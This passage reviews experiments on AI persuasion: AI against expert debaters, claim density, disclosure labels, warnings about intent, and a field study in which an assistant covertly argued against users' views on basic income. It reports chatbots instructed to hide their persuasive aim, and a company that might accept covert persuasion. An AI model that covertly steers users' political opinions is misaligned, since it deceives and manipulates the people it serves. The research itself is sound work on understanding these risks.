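| 56 elite debaters | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

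The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues that everyone argued about, and the best persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, the most persuasive human shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than AI's average in the same experiments. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

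The coaching let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's reply length and speed worked much better. An unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply and started answering in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

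The rules may have held the humans back a little, because they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, as a canvasser at a keyboard normally could. But a champion debater and a language model seem about equally persuasive when they write at the same slow speed, so most of AI's advantage comes from how much it can write in the time available.

The researchers kept the messenger's identity almost entirely out of this contest. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and did not ask them to guess. Many may have worked it out anyway, because the AI sent long replies within a second, which a person could hardly have typed. When the researchers slowed the AI down, people rated it as more human, but it persuaded them less.

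The human persuaders whom AI beat had skill, experience and a reason to try hard, but they were strangers to the people they were trying to convince. Hackenburg's team cites the experiment on texts between friends and warns that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

### Why do more claims persuade more?

In the contest with human experts, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. People who made more claims were also more persuasive.

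This relationship seems to flatten as the number of claims grows. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving of the number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists three possible reasons for the pattern but leaves open which is correct.

One explanation is that each claim works as evidence and adds a little to the case. A careful reader should respond this way if the claims are true. But participants were poor judges of truth. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

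This creates a problem for the simple Bayesian model, in which a source that seems only 10% likely to be reliable can barely move a reader, however much evidence it reports. The participants evidently considered their unknown partners more reliable than that. They had joined a study run by a university and a government institute, and may have assumed that nobody there would give them invented statistics. A persuader without a trusted name can still benefit from trust in the setting. The same claims might be much less persuasive in an unsolicited message, where readers lack that reason for trust.

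Another possibility is that most claims do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to the listener. If each claim has a chance q of being that one, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each claim has a 5% chance of succeeding with a given person (q = 5%), at least one of 12 claims would succeed with 46% of people, and at least one of 37 with 85%. A model that could predict which claim would matter to someone would then need only a few. Personalisation produced only small gains even though the models often had people's reasons for their opinions, which counts slightly against this explanation. But those reasons may have been a poor guide to what would change people's minds.

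People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo showed this in 1984 with another proposal for compulsory student exams. Students whom the exam would not affect were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to take it were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three if the arguments were strong, but less persuaded if they were weak. If AI-written arguments work this way, adding more of them to a poor case could persuade inattentive people but would make people with something at stake less likely to agree.

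The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so length is probably not the whole explanation. But when the researchers slowed the AI, they changed its length, speed and number of claims together. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by a little over six. This suggests that information mattered most, but it doesn't show whether good evidence or the impression of it persuaded people. Separating the two would require an experiment that keeps length fixed and varies the number and quality of claims separately.

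### Thirty-seven claims are not thirty-seven messages

These results are about information density, meaning how much one attentive person hears in a single sitting. They don't prove that flooding the public with messages works. If an operator spreads 37 claims over 37 posts, each post has to get people's attention separately, and someone who notices only two posts sees only two claims.

The results suggest that sending a short message to more people can shift opinion more in total than holding conversations with fewer. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points and a conversation by 9.0. If an operator could get two people to read the message for the same effort as one nine-minute conversation, the messages would produce a larger total shift (12.2 points against 9.0). The biggest change from AI is that conversations cost less, because they no longer require a persuader's time.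 Both methods depend on people reading or replying, and getting them to do so is much harder outside a paid experiment.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Information density is also a poor predictor of what people will do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' two experiments with real petitions, telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes. In the second experiment, it was the least effective of eight instructions for gaining signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The most effective instruction raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model combine all the other approaches, such as stirring emotion, asking for small commitments and helping people plan when to act.

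In conditions where people felt they had learned more, their attitudes also changed more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlation between feeling they had learned and signing was slightly negative in both experiments and could easily be due to chance.

It is unclear whether the approaches that most increase support for a petition also lead the most people to sign it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, even the first figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. All eight approaches in the second experiment also gained a similar number of signatures, which left little variation to predict. It is still risky to assume that the most convincing chatbot will also produce the most action.

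The team that tested AI against experts also tested it on charitable giving. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

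The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, because such information had influenced behaviour in the petition experiments. Facts can therefore encourage action when they concern the action itself and not just the issue. However, a pound that participants had only just received is easy to give away, and both persuaders were asking for donations to a charity that most people in Britain already know. An unknown persuader with an unknown cause would probably have found it harder to get donations.

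### How much remains after months?

A month after the earlier British experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on candidate preferences lasted more than a month. In the contest with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, which implies that about 14% of it remained.

If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The follow-up therefore suggests that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues. The follow-up also makes it less likely that people were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have little reason to keep doing so for most of a year.

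AI's lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). The AI's effect on donations was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later.

A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one conversation of about 14 minutes is still large by the standards of political campaigns, many of which have no measurable effect in a general election. We don't know whether the effects of several conversations would add up. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 turns from repeated persuasive conversations, responds to the complaint that researchers usually measure opinion only once, right after a single exposure.

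## Does it matter whom people believe they are talking to?

Participants in those experiments had no prior relationship with the AI that persuaded them, and often knew nothing about it. Researchers can test how much the apparent source matters by keeping an AI-written message the same and changing only who or what people believe wrote it. In a conversation, a model answers each person differently, so researchers can keep its instructions the same instead.

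### The same text under different labels

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies on which few people hold firm views and corrected factual errors in the messages by hand. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest saw no author label.

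Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The message moved people 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one (95% interval from 2.9 less to 0.8 more). It moved them 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label (1.7 less to 2.0 more). The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief in the label can't explain the result.

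For lawmakers, the comparison between the AI label and no label matters most, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. The experiment is good evidence that a compulsory AI label would not make such messages much less persuasive. It is weaker evidence that people treat an AI expert and a human expert alike. At the edge of the interval, the AI label would reduce a message's effect by about 30% compared with the human label, and older participants did respond less to the AI label. Both labels also included the word "expert", so the results may not apply to a plain notice that AI wrote something.

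In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Gallegos and colleagues wrote that any effect they had missed would be too small to be the main reason for a labelling law. In the published version, they are more cautious and point out that small effects can matter across a large population.

Labels have a larger effect when the AI-generated content is an image. *Labeling AI-generated media online* describes two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. An image serves as evidence that something happened, and learning that AI made it removes that evidence. By contrast, learning that AI wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

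### When people think they are talking to a human

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a false or unsupported belief each had described. They introduced it to some as an AI tool and to others as an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. After two rounds of conversation, confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the tone made a significant difference.

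Not everyone who was told they were talking to an "expert" believed it was a human. In comments at the end, 45% of this group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, but this comparison is less reliable than the original because people who notice an AI may differ from those who don't.

*Artificial Influence?* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) made the human identities more explicit. The study recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, and everyone in the treatment groups talked to ChatGPT. Some knew this, some thought they were talking to an expert on the subject, and others thought they were talking to another survey respondent who disagreed with them. All three versions made people less certain of their belief, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative.

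The supposed expert reduced certainty significantly more than the supposed fellow respondent did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, concludes that the strength of the content may matter more than the apparent speaker. Much of the effect evidently came from the content, since ChatGPT persuaded people under every identity. But the apparent speaker mattered too, because the expert had an advantage over the fellow respondent even though ChatGPT supplied the arguments for both. Goel notes that if the public came to distrust AI, persuaders would have a reason to pass its messages off as human.

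In a later experiment, a chatbot was clearly more persuasive when people thought it was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew it was an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less defensive with a machine.

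Part of that gap may come from leaving 87 people out of the analysis because they doubted that their partner was human. They were apparently about a third of those given the human label, and they may have been harder to persuade. If they had moved only as far as the AI-label group, including them would shrink the gap from about 6 points to about 4. If they hadn't moved at all, it would shrink to under 2.

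Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. Health is more personal than most conspiracy theories, and people may have become warier of chatbots by the time of the later experiment. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. However, they gave these ratings after the debate, so being persuaded may have made the partner seem neutral.

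A human label can also make people less critical of bad arguments. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as treating tradition as proof. On a five-point scale, people rated these flawed comments as follows:

| Label on the comments | Average rating of flawed comments |
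|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Logically sound comments received similar ratings under every label. People were about as critical of unlabelled comments as of AI-labelled ones, so the human labels seem to have made them less critical. The experiment measured judgements of logic, not changes of opinion, but it suggests a reason why Gallegos and colleagues saw so little difference. Their messages relied on evidence and contained no known errors, so there were few flaws for readers to overlook when they trusted the label.

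### Does knowing the AI's purpose make people resist?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge protects users. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent label, before and during the chat, identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions to argue for a named position, use facts and evidence to persuade, and hide that it was trying to persuade.

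Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 with the AI label. When people had also read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3. An equivalence test ruled out an effect of the AI label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

The AI label gave people almost no new information. Between 98% and 99% of each group said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. The experiment therefore shows that a label has little effect when people already know they are talking to an AI. We can't tell from it whether they would have responded differently to a human, or whether a label would help in a social media feed, where the author is less obvious.

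The instructions made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them. People thought of more objections and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they did not become noticeably angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the information as a package, so it is less clear which part of the instructions put people on guard. Everyone was told that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign promoting the policy, so even the group with no label had a strong hint of its purpose. The last group also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim, and people may have reacted more to the concealment than to the aim. A campaign that admits it wants to persuade might lose less influence.

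People can become more resistant without seeing any instructions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a language model, some participants read a short warning that these models can make mistakes by accident, that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. Both models usually argued against the participant's starting position.

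Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%), averaging the percentage reduction across issues. When they averaged in points instead, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points. The average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The warnings clearly helped, but because the two methods weight the issues differently, "by half" is only one reasonable summary of the effect.

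In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take. This made no significant difference, perhaps because they could work it out from the AI's first reply. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports the opposite pattern in two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A message meant to lower trust in AI-generated information did so, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Perhaps general doubt about AI gives readers little reason to question a particular article, while people warned about persuasion know what to look for in the conversation they are about to have, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

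### An AI that seems to favour the other party

Voters can judge a motive especially easily when it belongs to a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, gave 2,144 Americans different information about ChatGPT before it tried to correct one of their mistaken economic beliefs. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect.

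Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models can be biased, in no particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these two groups also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Democrats saw him with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House.

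After three rounds of conversation, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message. It fell by 0.93 points among those who saw the milder warning about the other party and by 0.86 among those who saw the stronger warning, which had the photograph. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the stronger warning cut the share who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%.

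Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the message about bias in general. This suggests that people responded to which side the AI seemed to be on, not just to the possibility that it was flawed. But the general message also said that companies try to correct bias, which may have weakened its effect.

The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between people with strong and weak party loyalties. It also did not depend on whether people's own party tends to hold the mistaken belief. If people had only been protecting their party's positions, those who disagreed with their party on the issue should have reacted differently.

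People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions also sent slightly more messages. In both cases, the information seems to have made people question the AI's case instead of ignoring it. That may be one reason most of the effect remained despite the partisan warnings, since people who argue with the AI still read its replies.

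### Writing like a member of the reader's party

If an apparent opponent persuades less, an operator might try to sound like an ally. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans, arguing for or against vaccine mandates, deporting illegal immigrants, or the claim that American elections are rigged. Of the 4,955 Americans in the study, some read messages in their own party's style and others read messages in the opposing party's.

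Overall, messages in the style of the reader's own party persuaded no better than messages in the other party's style or messages GPT-4 wrote without a role. But matching the reader's party added about 4 points over using the opposing party's style, both for messages claiming that elections are rigged and for messages against vaccine mandates.

The experiment mainly tested partisan style, so it isn't evidence that party identity doesn't matter. GPT-4 imitated partisan language and values, but the messages had no name or party label, and readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Cohen's students, by contrast, were told explicitly which party supported a welfare plan, and they responded strongly.

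Newer models may imitate partisans more convincingly, which might make them more persuasive. An operator could also open a message with "as a lifelong Republican". Neither the role-play experiment nor the research on bias warnings tested that. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that the AI leaned towards the other side, but never that it leaned towards theirs. Their results therefore show how much persuasiveness an AI loses by seeming to be an opponent, but not how much it might gain by seeming to be an ally.

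### Why motive matters more than being human

The Bayesian account of testimony helps explain why learning that a source is an AI usually has little effect on persuasion, while learning what the source wants has more. A source's claim is useful evidence only if the source is less likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Knowing that the source is a machine doesn't settle whether this is so. Some people think of AI as neutral and others as unreliable or slanted, so an AI label can raise some readers' trust and lower others'. Learning that the source would make the claim whether or not it was true should lower almost everyone's trust.

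Take the earlier example of a reader who gives a 40% chance to the claim that a new tax would raise rents. A trusted source makes that claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Now let s be the chance, in the reader's mind, that someone has instructed the source to make the claim regardless. The likelihood ratio becomes:

(0.8 × (1 − s) + s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + s)

| Suspicion that the source has such instructions (s) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after hearing the claim | Shift from 40% |
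|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 73% | 33 points |
| 10% | 2.9 | 66% | 26 points |
| 30% | 2.0 | 57% | 17 points |
| 60% | 1.4 | 47% | 7 points |
| 100% | 1.0 | 40% | None |

A 30% suspicion is enough to halve the shift in opinion. Changing the label from "human" to "AI" has no effect if it affects neither the reader's suspicion nor their view of the source's reliability.

The last row does not match what happened when people saw the chatbot's actual instructions. They could be certain it would argue for the policy regardless, yet it still moved them by 6.3 points. The table treats the source's word as the only evidence, but the chatbot also supplied facts. People may have discounted its conclusion while still believing much of what it told them about the policy, as a juror might believe a fact from a lawyer paid to take one side. Lin and colleagues' openly partisan chatbots also relied heavily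 on facts.

These warnings can protect people from a manipulator, but they weaken good persuasion as well as bad. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful and to defend the view of most economists, so the warnings left people holding more mistaken beliefs. A politician who accuses an accurate chatbot of bias could have the same effect. Orchinik and Rand want future research to find ways of making people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

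### Disliking AI outreach is different from resisting it

People can object to a campaign's use of AI and still be persuaded by it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured only the objection. They asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to people like them, using either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, either to inform or to persuade them. Nobody had the conversation, so the experiment provides no evidence about opinion change.

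The figures are differences on seven-point scales. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant.

| Reaction | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23* |
| Acceptability | −0.58* | −0.55* | −0.50* | −0.57* |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom to decide | 0.19* | 0.27* | 0.87* | 0.79* |
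| Intention to avoid the campaign in future | 0.38* | 0.50* | 0.42* | 0.56* |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55* | 0.48* | 0.38* | 0.40* |

People disapproved of AI outreach about as much as of open persuasion, but for somewhat different reasons. Persuasion made them feel that their freedom to make up their own minds was under threat. AI had a much smaller effect on that feeling, and more people objected that campaigns shouldn't operate this way. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI and persuasion to reinforce each other's negative effects, but found no sign of this in the United States. In the United Kingdom, AI changed several of the reactions less when the outreach was already persuasive.

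Disapproval did not make people less willing to talk to the AI. In the United Kingdom, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot than others were, so AI could help campaigns reach some people whom human canvassers rarely do. But stated willingness is a poor guide to behaviour, and very few of those who saw Chen and colleagues' advert went on to have a real conversation.

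In the experiment that disclosed the chatbot's instructions, the AI label alone did not make people think worse of the campaign. This is compatible with the finding that AI outreach harms a campaign's standing, because everyone in the experiment talked to an AI and nearly all of them knew it. Any disapproval of AI would therefore have affected the group with no label too, and detecting it would have required a comparison with people who talked to a human campaigner.

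A campaign could therefore persuade the person in the conversation but lose support among people who only read about its methods. A covert operator faces less risk because it has no public reputation to protect unless someone exposes it.

### None of these sources was a trusted messenger

These experiments compare sources unfamiliar to the participants, who met an unnamed expert, a journalist they had never read or a chatbot they had no history with. Nobody received a message from a sister, a pastor or a creator they had followed for years. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they removed the author's identity, institution and platform, and that their findings apply mainly to messages without that context.

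If an experiment finds that changing a message's label has no effect, it shows only that the labels it compared gave readers similar reasons to believe the message. In the rent example, an experiment that swapped one stranger for another whom the reader considers equally reliable would find no source effect, but a friend whom the reader considers far more reliable could still raise belief much further. Hovland and Weiss would have missed most of the effect of credibility if they had compared Oppenheimer only with another respected physicist.

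Trust in the research setting may also hide differences between sources. If participants believe the claims mainly because a university is running the study, changing the author's label will matter less than it would in an unsolicited message.

In a direct test, researchers would have either a friend or a stranger send people the same AI-written argument, and would tell some people in each group that AI wrote it. Most friends would refuse to send an argument they disagreed with, so the researchers would need to assign the sender at random among willing friends. This would show how much a friend's name adds, and how much of that advantage remains when the recipient learns that the friend didn't write the argument.

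The closest evidence on that last question comes from Nahar and colleagues' study, though its commenters were also strangers. Participants took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and they trusted commenters with that label more than those labelled as AI. If people judge their friends the same way, someone with a loyal audience could let AI write political messages, admit it, and keep much of that audience's trust.

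## How much persuasion reaches people outside paid experiments?

In most experiments so far, researchers chose a subject and paid people to read about or discuss it. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes seldom ask about politics, and a chatbot that keeps raising the subject may put them off. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and users quickly noticed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla designed their 2026 field experiment to test how much a subtler chatbot could change opinions in everyday use.

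### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues built an assistant much like ChatGPT and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. About 4,400 signed up. They spent four weeks getting used to it, partly through paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

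| Group | People | Assistant for the next eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income | Unrelated subject |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Unrelated subject |
| One open conversation | 632 | Ordinary | A chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income |

The covert assistant's instructions allowed it to raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. All participants could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

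Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion should have been easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and everyday questions about work and money make it easy to bring up naturally.

Even so, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from near zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

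### Why did eight weeks achieve so little?

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see the assistant mention basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money, which created more chances for the assistant to mention it. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer chances. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work. The midterm elections came up in about 0.7%, although they were only weeks away.

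But rarity explains only part of the gap. Covert persuasion reached about 51% of people and moved those it reached by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations (see the first section). Multiplying these two figures gives roughly the overall effect. The table compares the overall effect with what it would have been if the covert arguments had been as strong as the open conversation, or had reached everyone.

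| Scenario | People reached | Effect on each | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation with everyone | 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Covert arguments as strong as the open conversation | 51% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Covert arguments as they were | 51% | 0.068 | 0.035 |
| Covert arguments as they were, but reaching everyone | 100% | 0.068 | 0.068 |

Reaching everyone would only have doubled the effect. The larger problem was that the arguments did little to persuade the people they reached.

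In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. An aside in a chat about household budgets has little room for the many checkable claims that made AI so persuasive in the British experiments.

More asides did not clearly make the assistant more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings for asides. The third with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet the effect on them was no larger. However, the margin of error is wide enough to hide a difference as large as the average effect.

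Some of the gap may also come from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while people in the covert group might have read their last argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the average. The researchers chose this analysis afterwards and did not assign these people at random, so this is only weak evidence that earlier effects had faded. They cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, and nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. If 40% of it remained after a month, as in the earlier British experiment, it would have fallen to about 0.14 standard deviations.

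Secrecy does not seem to explain why the persuasion was weak. During the four weeks before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. It secretly argued to some that social media is good for mental health and gave others a balanced account. The secret advocacy moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. By nine weeks the effect was no longer detectable. Although this persuasion was covert, it was not brief, because the assistant could argue its case throughout a conversation that participants had agreed to have.

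### Did trust help, and did users notice?

Covert persuasion had an estimated effect of 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 among those who hadn't. That is what one would expect if trust makes a source more persuasive, but a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). Four weeks is also a short time to build trust, so the experiment is a weak test of how persuasive a chatbot could be after years of daily use.

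On five-point scales, the covert group rated their assistant 0.13 points higher than the control group rated theirs for trying to persuade them, and 0.12 points higher for bias. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as other participants trusted theirs, and they sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues argue from this that a company would have to choose between subtle persuasion that has little effect and forceful persuasion that drives away customers. The open conversation did increase perceived bias about ten times as much as covert persuasion did. But covert persuasion reduced goodwill by only about 0.14 points out of five, with no detectable drop in use. A company whose users would find it hard to switch might accept that loss.

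The researchers note that their study could overstate or understate the effect of real chatbots. Real chatbots might have less effect because most political issues are more polarised than basic income, and because the study's payments and suggested questions created extra opportunities for persuasion. But a determined company could make a chatbot more persuasive by training it to persuade instead of just instructing it to, or by drawing on slanted sources. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have put them on guard.

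### What does one persuaded voter cost?

A campaign can avoid waiting for basic income to come up by inviting people to an openly political conversation, but then it has to pay for their attention. Chen and colleagues combine Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, into a single price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on that person

They estimated this price for unskippable YouTube adverts and for three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot.

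| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through the survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The 2026 journal version gives nearly the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* A "persuaded voter" here means one additional supporter of a policy several weeks later, not an extra vote for a candidate.

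The chatbot's advantage depends almost entirely on an assumption about how much of each effect would remain outside the experiment. In the survey experiment, the human video and the chatbot each had a lasting effect of about five points. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would remain when ordinary viewers saw it on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

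At five cents a view, the advert's cost per persuaded voter is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives outside paid experiments. The cost is $100 if 1% survives, $48 if 2.1% survives (the same as the cheapest chatbot method), and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. A share as low as 1% is conceivable, since campaign contact late in a general election has almost no average effect. But chatbots would probably lose some of their effect in those conditions too. Chen and colleagues found that people who came through Meta seemed less engaged in the conversation than paid survey-takers.

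Adverts are also much easier to scale up than conversations. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers, and an effect of 0.05 percentage points would mean about 21,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Meta has a far larger audience, but fewer than 1% of the people who saw the paid advert had a real conversation.

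Models released since those experiments are more persuasive than campaign adverts. Doubling a chatbot's effect halves its cost per persuaded voter, but it doesn't make people more willing to start a conversation with it. Simon (2026) says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

### Chatbots that text voters

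Campaigns can also start conversations by text message, and some in the United States used AI to do this before the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what people care about and sometimes try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that the campaign saw the chatbot as another way to make people feel listened to, although Parsi is "personally pretty against AI".

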